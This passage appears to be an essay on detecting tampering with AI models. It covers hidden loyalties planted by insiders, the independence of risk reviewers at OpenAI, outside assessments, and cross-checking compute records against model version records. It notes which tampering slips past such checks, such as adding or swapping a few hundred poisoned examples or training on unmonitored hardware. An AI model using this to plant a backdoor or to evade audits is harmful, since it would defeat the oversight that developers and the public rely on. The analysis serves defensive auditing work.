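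Reviewers are also vulnerable because management usually decides who they are. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes repeated reorganisations at OpenAI. It also includes an argument for the split, that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Whatever the reason in this case, a risk team is poor protection against management if management can dissolve it.

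OpenAI has two arrangements that depend less on its executives. In one, its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested delays, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But the committee can act only on what it learns.

The second arrangement brings outsiders into the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Discussions with employees could be especially useful, since an engineer might mention a strange job that isn't in any record. Goodfire specialises in the inner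 workings of models, which are a more promising place to look for a hidden loyalty than a model's answers. But OpenAI invited the assessors and agrees the scope of their work with them. To protect against tampering by its leadership, they would need access that the leadership couldn't withdraw if an inquiry became awkward.

### Matching compute records with version records

Compute records are the one source of evidence here that doesn't have to come from the people who may have tampered with the model, provided an outsider owns the sensors. The version record contains the company's account of how it made each model, and the compute records show what its chips were doing. Comparing them could reveal several kinds of mismatch:

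- **A run with no matching version.** The sensors detected training, but the version record has no resulting weights. Most experiments end in abandoned models, so this is useful only if the company records the output of every run, including those it throws away.
- **A version with no matching run.** The company is using weights that none of its monitored chips produced. They may have come from unmonitored chips, as in a model swap.
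- **A run of the wrong size.** The entry might list 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, which would take about eight GPU-hours on the model with 200 billion active weights. If the chips trained for 68, the company has something to explain.
- **A run at the wrong time.** The approved version is dated Monday, but the job that supposedly made it was still running on Tuesday.

A version with no matching run is probably the most useful of these. An auditor can trace each model in service back to a real run by checking perhaps a few dozen versions, whereas looking for unexplained runs means going through thousands of experiments. Tracing also helps when monitoring misses a chip. Someone can train on a hidden server without setting off any sensor, but the weights still need a false history before the company can put them into service.

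OpenAI already has part of the list that such matching requires. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure. The system covers every research job in which a model produces output, including the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning. A model produces no such output during ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, so a list of only these jobs would miss that kind of training.

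Matching can't find small discrepancies. If an insider adds 250 bad examples to an approved job with 100,000, the run lasts 0.25% longer, well within normal variation. If they replace existing examples instead, the run may not last any longer.

The records would still help if someone later discovered a loyalty in the released model. Investigators could test earlier versions to find the first one with the loyalty, then examine the data from the run that produced it. With 50 versions and a reliable test for the loyalty, they could find that version in about six tests by halving the range each time.
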